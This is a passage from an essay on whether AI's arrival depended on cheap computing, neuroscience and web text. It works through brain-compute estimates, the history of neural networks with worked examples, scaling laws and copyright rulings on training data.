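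The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 100 million. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He distinguishes what is enough from what is necessary by comparing the brain to an old brick bridge. A builder who counts its bricks learns how many are enough for a bridge there, but a better design might use far fewer.

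### How long to wait

If the computation that a fixed sum buys keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(needed ÷ available)

Carlsmith reports that in 2020 a V100, a graphics chip costing about $10,000, could do up to 10^14 FLOP per second. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, a $10,000 chip must become 10 times faster, which takes 3.3 doublings (log2 of 10). At 2.5 years per doubling, that would take about eight years, until 2028. If matching the brain takes 10^18, the chip must become 10,000 times faster, which takes 13.3 doublings, or 33 years, until 2053. The thousandfold disagreement about the brain therefore moves the date by ten doublings, or 25 years.

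With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the same disagreement would move the date by only 17 years. Moravec thought computers were doubling in performance every 12 months in the late 1990s, and at that rate the date would move by 10 years. At the pre-war rate, it would move by 230 years.

Even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power matters little to whether machine intelligence appears at all, because a millionfold underestimate adds only 20 doublings in computing per dollar. But this is true only while the doublings continue. If prices stopped falling while affordable computers were still a thousand times too weak, closing the gap would require spending a thousand times as much.

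Moravec's predicted date for the hardware has held up fairly well. He expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. If one of his instructions is counted as one FLOP, the V100 reached that speed at ten times the price in 2020. If performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, the price would fall to $1,000 by about 2028.

The result also depends on whose budget one uses. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), a published exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress was supposed to follow the median researcher's computer or the most powerful one available to any researcher. The two can reach a given speed decades apart. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 2020, above the range Carlsmith estimated for the brain by counting signals. Moravec had argued that nobody would use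 such an expensive machine to imitate one person when people were so much cheaper.

A computer fast enough to run a program may not be fast enough to train it. The full version of Carlsmith's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. The brain comparison leaves out both the computation needed for training and the difficulty of finding a method that works.

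John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought AI lacked only the right methods. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy considered existing computers sufficient and joked that the field was waiting for "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The success of language models supports Moravec's view, since training them takes vastly more computation than any machine of the 1970s could have supplied. But language models also needed better methods and a great deal of text, so their success doesn't show that computation was enough.

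### Chips for games

Several groups built special hardware for neural networks in the 1990s, but the breakthrough came from chips designed for video games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to multiply large grids of numbers quickly, and training a neural network takes the same kind of multiplication. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the huge and competitive games market with driving down the price of graphics chips, or GPUs, which could speed up learning by a factor of 50 or more.

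Games made graphics chips cheap, but the chips were still hard to use for anything else. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) explains that until 2007, programmers had to rewrite a calculation as a series of graphics operations, which was hard to do and to debug. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing ordinary programs that run on its graphics chips. Nvidia took a risk by supporting CUDA on cards that most buyers would use only for games, at a time when there was hardly any market for neural networks.

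Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, used graphics processors to cut the time needed to train a network with 100 million adjustable numbers from several weeks to about a day. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses 18.9% of the time, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system. They used two GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games, each of which could do about 1.5 × 10^12 floating-point operations per second (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

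The history so far fits the premise that the ingredients of AI accumulate for reasons unrelated to AI. Millions of people paid for better-looking games, and AI researchers got cheap hardware as a by-product. CUDA was less certain to happen, because it depended on the judgement of Nvidia's managers. Apple and several chip companies published a rival standard, OpenCL, in 2008, which suggests that somebody else would soon have made graphics chips usable for general computing. But OpenCL came after CUDA, so it isn't independent evidence of this.

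A rich company could also train large networks without graphics chips. At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 processor cores, as described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012). Their network and task were different, so the costs of the two results can't be compared fairly, but a university group would have found it hard to borrow a thousand machines. Without games, large networks would probably still have appeared, but later, and fewer groups would have had them. The chips may also have favoured neural networks over other kinds of AI, an idea known as the hardware lottery, which would have affected the form AI took.

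The premise fits the 2020s less well, because companies now design the most powerful chips for AI itself. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) reports that demand from AI companies raised the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and depends on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Sterelny's distinction between whole populations and central command applies here. Millions of gamers could hardly have stopped buying all at once, but a supply chain with so few owners is easier to interrupt, and the United States already restricts chip exports to China.

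### Moore's law as a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every year and predicted it would continue to do so. Ten years later he expected a somewhat slower pace. People call the trend Moore's law, although no law of physics requires it.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the trend was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company that expects its rivals to double their chips' capacity in two years has to plan for the same, and if every company does so, the prediction comes true. Moravec writes that doubling every two years "became an industry given" and that companies which fell behind lost business. From the 1990s the industry also published roadmaps setting out what each coming generation of chips would need, so that the makers of materials and factory equipment could prepare at the same time.

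Computing costs fell more slowly in the two decades after Moore's 1965 prediction than in the two decades before it. Nordhaus estimates that they fell by about 45% a year from 1945 to 1955 and 43% from 1955 to 1965, then by 36% in the following decade and 22% in the one after that. The decline sped up again only after 1985. If belief in the prediction had been the main cause, prices should have fallen faster after 1965. Something else must have started the fall, most likely the demand for computing and the large room for improvement in early electronics.

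Planning may still have kept chips improving through difficult periods. Moravec writes that in the mid-1970s engineers published many warnings that chips were close to their limits, because of heat, impurities and the wavelength of the light used to make them. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them when the need arose. But planning did not prevent the end of Dennard scaling, so expectations can direct money towards a problem without guaranteeing a solution.

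### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The computation that goes into a system is the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Between 1960 and 1990, spending per system fell while computation per dollar rose. Moravec estimates that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold in that period, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. A machine that fast cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, but by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer could match it. Funding had become tighter and more research groups were sharing it, so researchers used nearly all the benefit of falling prices to buy cheaper machines and more of them. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

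Since 2020 AI companies have increased the computation used in training mainly by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026), training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. This roughly matches the price figures. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, fivefold growth requires spending to rise about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49). On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the growth, and bigger budgets for the rest.

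Epoch AI also attributes the growth in training computation since 2018 to three changes. Faster chips multiplied it by about 1.4 a year, using more chips at once by 1.7, and training for longer by 1.5. Spending has also risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

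Epoch AI estimates that training computation for the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is 13.3 doublings. If budgets had stayed at their 2020 level, the waiting-time formula implies that falling prices alone would have taken roughly 23 years to deliver that growth if the price of computation halved every 1.7 years, or 33 years if it halved every 2.5. The largest training runs of 2026 would not have been affordable until the 2040s or 2050s.

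Better methods would have shortened the wait. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Chips have improved much more slowly, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, such as more efficient models. But companies probably found some of these better methods through expensive experiments that a frozen budget would have ruled out.

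Cheap hardware is therefore much better evidence that machine intelligence would appear at some point than that it would appear in the 2020s. Barnett and colleagues say that the computing power for GPT-4 became available around 2020, but that date applies to a buyer with as much money as OpenAI. For someone with a thousandth of the budget, it comes ten doublings later, between about 2037 and 2045. A defender of the ingredients argument can reply that somebody was bound to spend the larger sum in the hope of profit. That may be right, but it is a claim about investors, and between 1960 and 1990 they did not buy faster computers for the typical AI program even though prices were falling rapidly.

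## What knowledge of the brain contributed

Cheap computing helps only if someone knows what to compute. In the ingredients argument, researchers got this knowledge from the brain by finding out how nerve cells work and copying the principle in software, which produced machines that learn. If that was the only route, slower progress in neuroscience could have left the world with plenty of chips and text but no language models. If mathematics and engineering could have led to the same methods, the argument loses an ingredient but becomes harder to refute, because fewer things had to happen.

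Specialists disagree about how much neuroscience contributed to AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) wrote in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience". Gershman (2024) concluded in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas passed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

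### The logical neuron

The usual starting point is the model in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent. In their model, it fires when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a fixed threshold, unless any inhibitory input is active.

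A unit with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 computes "A and B". With a threshold of 1, the same unit computes "A or B". Computing "not A" requires an extra input that is always active, because a unit that nothing excites never fires. The unit also has a threshold of 1 and an inhibitory connection from A. The extra input makes the unit fire unless A fires and blocks it.

Such units can compute any logical function of a fixed set of inputs. Each combination of inputs for which the answer should be yes gets a unit that fires for that combination alone, and all these units connect to a final one with a threshold of 1. For example, "exactly one of A and B" is true in two cases, A without B and B without A. Each case needs a unit with one excitatory input, one inhibitory input and a threshold of 1, and the final unit fires if either of these two units fires.

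McCulloch and Pitts drew on little biology. They cited three works, all on logic, and the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). The framework came from an interest in the brain rather than accurate knowledge of it. It described the brain poorly but turned out to be a useful design for machines.

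The model also had some influence on computers. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano points out in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* that John von Neumann's 49-page report on the design of digital computers, written in 1945, cited only McCulloch and Pitts. But Konrad Zuse had a programmable digital computer running in Berlin in 1941, so building one did not require a theory of neurons.

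### Hebb's rule and the perceptron

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the wiring never changes, so their networks cannot learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Modellers usually write this as:

change in weight = learning rate × sender's activity × receiver's activity

If the learning rate is 0.1 and both neurons have an activity of 1, the weight rises by 0.1. If either has an activity of 0, the weight stays the same. The formula doesn't take the right answer into account, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog strengthens the connections that caused the mistake. The 1993 paper *Biased Random-Walk Learning* called Hebb's rule the only learning rule that experiments had verified, but also found it profoundly limited compared with the methods engineers were using.

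Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, used errors to guide learning in his perceptron of 1958. His rule adds the inputs to the weights when a unit should have fired but didn't, and subtracts them when it fired but shouldn't have. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.2 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.2 and the unit doesn't fire. If it should have fired, the rule changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.7, and the unit will fire the next time it receives those inputs. The full rule also adjusts the threshold. If any set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

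Rosenblatt also built a machine, the Mark I. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* describes a serious research programme, backed by mathematics and simulations, that later readers remembered mainly for its extravagant press coverage.

### The perceptron controversy

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about what perceptrons can't do. The best-known example is detecting when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. Suppose a single unit has weights a and b and threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t must be above 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so a and b must each be at least t. Their sum is then at least 2t, which is more than t, so any unit that meets these two conditions also wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

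Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons in which fixed detectors each cover part of a picture and one trainable unit adds up their outputs. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even only if at least one detector covers every dot in the picture. It can tell whether a figure is in one piece only if its detectors cover more dots as the picture grows.

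These proofs are correct, but they apply only to networks with a single layer of trainable weights. Two layers can compute "exactly one of A and B", as the construction from 1943 shows, but researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert judged that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", but they offered this only as an intuition.

Many people nonetheless read the book as a judgment on neural networks in general. In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined how this reading became the official history, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. He attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had its own funding and authority. Symbolic AI programs machines to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. According to KubeDojo's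 *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, a research director at the US Office of Naval Research, who compared the navy's support for Rosenblatt with the much larger sums that the defence research agency ARPA gave to symbolic AI.

*One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) retells the official history of the affair as a fairy tale. Symbolic AI sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill Snow White, who stands for neural networks, and they bring back a pig's heart as proof. Readers had similarly mistaken their book, *Perceptrons*, for proof that neural networks were dead.

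Olazaran (1991) had earlier interviewed researchers in the United States and argued, in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, that people can always interpret scientific evidence in more than one way, and that arguments end when one side gathers enough allies and resources. On this view, the winner's technical superiority is a result of winning and cannot explain it. That fits the 1960s quite well, since nobody had shown that layered networks were hopeless. It fits the later history less well, because networks returned partly by getting lower error rates on tasks both sides cared about.

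*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes how early neural network research ended in three groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved into adaptive filters, which clean up signals on telephone lines, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute moved towards symbolic AI and robots. Rosenblatt, who led the third group, died in 1971. A few others kept working on networks through the 1970s, including Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Stephen Grossberg in the United States.

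The approach would probably have survived the loss of any one of them, because they worked in different countries and did not depend on the same institution. Even if all of them had given up, Widrow's filters would have stayed in use, because telephone companies had no reason to drop them over a dispute about AI. These filters adjusted their weights to reduce an error, much as a simple neural network does, and somebody might later have stacked them in layers. But an engineer who wants a clearer telephone line has little reason to try to recognise faces with the same equation, so without people who believed in networks as models of the mind, the revival of the 1980s could have come much later.

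### From cats to convolutional networks

Computer vision is the field that most clearly borrowed from biology. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the brains of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light into their eyes. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge or bar at a certain angle in one small part of the view. Complex cells responded to the same pattern anywhere in a somewhat larger area.

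In 1980 Fukushima built this arrangement into a program, the neocognitron. One layer of units detects small features, the next responds if a feature appears anywhere in a small area, and further pairs of layers combine the features into larger shapes. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. These are convolutional networks, the type that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used to sort photographs in 2012.

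A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in an image. If 10,000 units each received input from a patch of 3 by 3 points and had their own weights, training would have to set 90,000 weights. Because the units share the same weights, training has to set only nine, and a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere in the image.

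Brains don't reuse one filter across the whole visual field. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper reported that simple cells responded to areas of different shapes, ranging from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field in width, so the cells were not shifted copies of one another. The shared filter that cuts 90,000 weights to nine therefore contradicts the biology. Engineers already knew how to slide one filter along a signal, and *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, an assessment from June 2026, credits signal processing and optimisation alongside Hubel and Wiesel. The cat experiments did supply the plan of alternating layers that build large shapes from small features.

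### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's rule works for one layer of weights because the inputs and the right answer are both known. In a deeper network, the correct outputs for the middle units aren't known. Backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the error at the output.

Take a network with one input, one middle unit and one output. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3. For simplicity, each unit passes on whatever it receives. The right answer is 2.

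1. Run the network forwards. The middle unit receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3, which is 1 too high.
2. Multiply this error by the number that came in over the second weight. That gives 1 × 1 = 1, the slope for the second weight.
3. Pass the error back through the second weight. Any change in the middle unit triples on its way to the output, so the middle unit's share is 1 × 3 = 3.
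4. Multiply that share by the number that came in over the first weight. That gives 3 × 2 = 6, the slope for the first weight.
5. Move each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and the second from 3 to 2.99.

The output is now 2 × 0.44 × 2.99 = 2.63, so the error has shrunk from 1 to 0.63. The method, which several people worked out separately, applies the chain rule of calculus to half the squared error. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight and takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Testing a million weights one at a time would take a million forward runs.

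Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function to the sum at each unit, and the backward pass multiplies the error by that function's slope. This rules out the all-or-none neuron of 1943, whose output is flat except for one sudden jump, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and no error passes back. To train deep networks this way, researchers had to replace the all-or-none output, the feature of real neurons that McCulloch and Pitts had started from, with graded outputs.

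Neuroscientists were not impressed by the rest of it either. Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and had since turned to the brain, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of these networks were "unrealistic in important respects". One difficulty is that the error in the example has to be multiplied on its way back by 3, the strength of the forward connection. Signals mostly cross a synapse in one direction, so a brain would need a separate backward connection of matching strength. *Intelligence is not Artificial* makes the same objection, that connections between neurons are far from symmetric, and adds that nobody has found a mechanism that carries errors back beyond a single synapse.

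Researchers have since suggested ways brains might do something like backpropagation, so the objection may not be final. But even if brains do use a form of it, neuroscientists went looking for it after engineers had shown that it worked.

### Attention

In the mid-2010s the leading programs for language were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and feed their earlier state back in. Buonomano notes that the brain inspired this design. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which drops the feedback loops and relies on an operation called attention. Today's large language models are based on the transformer.

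Attention lets a network update its representation of each word with information from other words. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with other words' keys to calculate how much of each of their values to use. In "The cat left the mat because it was hungry", the network has to connect "it" to "cat". Suppose the query for "it" is (2, 0), the key for "cat" is (1, 0) and the key for "mat" is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of the query and each key, then adding the products, gives "cat" a score of 2 and "mat" a score of 0. The network then raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 1, and divides each by their total to get shares of 88% and 12%. It mixes the values for "cat" and "mat" in those proportions and adds the result to its representation of "it". A real transformer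 does this for all the words available to it, many times over, and uses much longer lists.

The name "attention" suggests a link with the brain, and some authors take it seriously. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) connects earlier image programs, which looked at one part of a picture after another as eyes do, with programs that select what to read from memory, including some for translation. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) says that the transformer's operation emulates covert attention, the ability to attend to something without looking at it. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) says only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" such networks. In 2026 Zador and colleagues counted attention among the insights that engineers had drawn from a specific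 finding in neuroscience.

The more modest claim of 2023 is easier to defend. Buonomano argues that a transformer's attention operation measures how strongly each pair of words is related, while attention in a brain adjusts processing according to expectations and intentions. He adds that the operation multiplies two sets of activities by each other, which would be difficult for neurons, whereas most network operations multiply activities by fixed weights. Search engines also give more weight to what is relevant, and "query", "key" and "value" are database terms. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) attributes the transformer's dominance to how well it scales on existing hardware, not to biological plausibility. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at the same time, which suits graphics chips far better than processing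 them in order.

### Would mathematics have been enough?

Hassabis and colleagues give the best general reason for studying the brain. The number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast and very few are likely to work, so it makes sense to study the one design that does. They also list specific techniques that drew on neuroscience. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network does not rely too much on any of them, came from thinking about how irregularly neurons fire. Experience replay, in which a game-playing program stores past events and learns from them again, came from theories of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

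They make a similar claim for reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, and trace one of its main methods to experiments on animal learning. But Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much of the early work, already had most of the animal data in 1981 and could explain it properly only after Sutton worked out the mathematics of learning from predictions. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link* likewise says that the field has deep roots in control theory and that the link with dopamine signals in the brain came later.

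*The brain as a blueprint* (2025) concludes that breakthroughs in neuroscience "in large part enabled" deep learning. An April 2026 essay, *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, replies that such accounts dismiss the hard work of engineers. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou takes a middle position, arguing that neuroscience can suggest what to try, but researchers usually need mathematics and engineering to make it work.

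Statistics had many of the parts of a neural network. A unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs is a linear regression, which astronomers were using in the early 1800s. In 1981 two statisticians, Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle, published projection pursuit regression, which takes several weighted sums of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function to each and adds the results. A neural network with one middle layer has the same form. *Historical Context and Timeline* describes a separate line of work from statistics through Widrow's adaptive filters to optimisation, though not an entirely separate one, since Widrow called his device the Adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron".

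Statisticians had less reason to make such models enormous. They usually preferred models with few adjustable numbers, because a model with too many can fit chance patterns in its data and then predict badly. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks through the decades when they were unpopular, said on a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, that it is not initially plausible that big networks of simple units could do really complicated things. "It's because of neuroscience, that people explored neural nets at all," he said. On this account, knowledge of the brain mattered mainly because it gave a few people the confidence to persist with a method that performed badly for a long time. That probably affected when AI arrived more than whether it did.

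Without that confidence, people would have had to discover by accident that larger models work better. With computing so cheap, somebody would probably have fitted a very large regression and noticed that it kept improving as it grew. The methods might also have turned out much the same. On the same panel, Ilya Sutskever cited growing evidence that artificial networks and brains represent images and language more similarly than one would expect. If so, the task strongly influences the solution, and a researcher who had never heard of neurons could arrive at something similar.

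Hinton's argument also requires very little biology. People had to know that brains consist of many connected cells and suspect that experience changes the connections. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had argued for both in the 1890s, half a century before the first electronic computers. It is hard to imagine a society that can make silicon chips but has never looked at a brain through a good microscope.

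More detailed knowledge of the brain could still matter for abilities that machines lack. Hinton told the panel that for 50 years he had thought AI would work better if it were more like the brain, but that he no longer really believed this. Hassabis thought the brain could still inspire AI research, though perhaps less than it once had. Zador and colleagues disagree, and argue in their 2026 paper that scaling alone is unlikely to produce machines that handle unfamiliar objects well, keep learning after training, or use as little energy as an animal. In 2023 Zador and colleagues had expected that most of the work towards general AI would be matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be considerably smaller. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics without first matching animals in these abilities. This counts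 against the expected order, but it doesn't show whether a machine can learn to clear a dinner table in the same way.

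## Data from the web

A network's weights change only in response to examples, so a good method and a fast computer are useless without data. A language model trained on only ten sentences would learn little else, even if it processed them a million times. More computing can only partly make up for missing data.

### How data limits a model

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a scaling law to the results. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computation. Theirs was:

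L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and L is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%, and lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, the weights that training sets.
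- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable.
- A and α determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Most large models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, including OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. With D fixed at 300 billion, the data term is always 410.7 ÷ (3 × 10^11)^0.28 = 0.251, and only the size term can shrink:

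| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| 1.75 trillion | 0.028 | 0.251 | 1.969 |
| 17.5 trillion | 0.013 | 0.251 | 1.954 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.937, slightly lower than an infinitely large model could reach on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on a set of exam-like questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

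The paper's constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded β too coarsely. Their fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

With these constants, the lowest possible loss on 300 billion tokens is 1.949, and Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, so a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla after all. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so matching Chinchilla on a fifth of the text would take nearly seven times the computation.

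Later work has made the formula even less certain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the smaller runs and got a β of about 0.46. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) showed that size and data interact, which a simple sum cannot represent. They also showed that the old formula errs most when the two are badly out of balance, as they are in the table above. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) compared a standard fit to four published sets of training runs with other fits that matched the data at least as well. For runs far larger than any in the data, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

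The advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). All these versions of the formula include a term that only more data can reduce.

### ImageNet

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, set out to collect labelled photographs of nearly everything English has a noun for. Most people in her field were trying to improve their methods and tested them on much smaller collections. Colleagues advised her against the project, and she struggled to get grants for it. Paid students would have needed decades to find the pictures, so her team downloaded candidates from image search engines and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check them. Deng, Li and colleagues presented *ImageNet* in 2009, with 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. Krizhevsky,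 Sutskever and Hinton trained their 2012 network on part of a later version.

ImageNet only partly fits the premise that the ingredients of AI accumulate for reasons unrelated to AI. People put photographs online to show them to each other, but sorting millions of them took deliberate effort. Without Li, a collection this good might have come years later, though somebody would probably have made one eventually. A group at MIT had already gathered 80 million tiny pictures from the web by 2008, but with much less reliable labels.

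### Text that people wrote for other reasons

Language models don't need people to label their training text, because the next word serves as the right answer. By the 2010s people had written an enormous amount of text online to sell things, argue, or help strangers. In 2007 Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away, so that people outside the big search companies can use them. A filtered version of Common Crawl's data made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix.

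Turning this text into good training data took deliberate work. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, combined each year's public training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Most of the collections were drawn from the same source, Common Crawl, so the gain from better text came largely from choosing better pages. The models were very small, and careful selection may matter less for large ones.

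### If the web had been closed

The web did not have to be free. In early 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that some users would have to pay for its Gopher software, a rival to the web. That April CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, gave up its rights to the web's software, and users soon abandoned Gopher. This suggests that free networks tend to win when people can choose. But France's Minitel charged for most services by the minute and lasted from the early 1980s until 2012 with the backing of the state telephone company.

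On a paid web, people would still have written a great deal, but the companies that ran the services would have owned the copies. A university group or a new company like OpenAI could not simply have downloaded them.

Books would have been the obvious substitute for text from the web. They supplied 30% of Chinchilla's training text, or 420 billion tokens. That was three quarters of a collection of 4 million books, so the whole collection held about 560 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as GPT-3 trained on. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, which at the same average length would hold 5.6 trillion tokens, four times as many as Chinchilla used. Google could have trained a model like Chinchilla without the web, though the model would have learned less about programming and casual conversation.

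Copyright law could have blocked the use of both sources. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled that scanning books to make them searchable, as Google had done, was fair use, an exception to copyright. The opposite ruling might have discouraged companies from copying text long before anyone trained GPT-3.

The first rulings on training language models came in June 2025, after the technology was already in wide use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books the company had bought. The Decoder's *Anthropic won a fair use hearing* reports that the company had also downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate sites, which Alsup did not excuse. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book.

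Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, largely because the thirteen authors had no meaningful evidence that AI would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In September 2026 an appeals court ruled in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence that a start-up had no right to train a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished this tool from AI that writes new text.

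Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that the appeals court counted lost licence fees as harm to the copyright owner, while Judges Alsup and Chhabria did not. If courts extend the appeals court's view to language models, companies may have to pay for the text they train on.

At the settlement's $3,000 per book, 4 million books would cost $12 billion. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but $12 billion is 12 times what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. The settlement was for piracy, so it probably overstates what a licence would cost. Under Alsup's ruling, a company only needs to buy a used copy and scan it. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article from July 2026, reports that AI companies are ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time.

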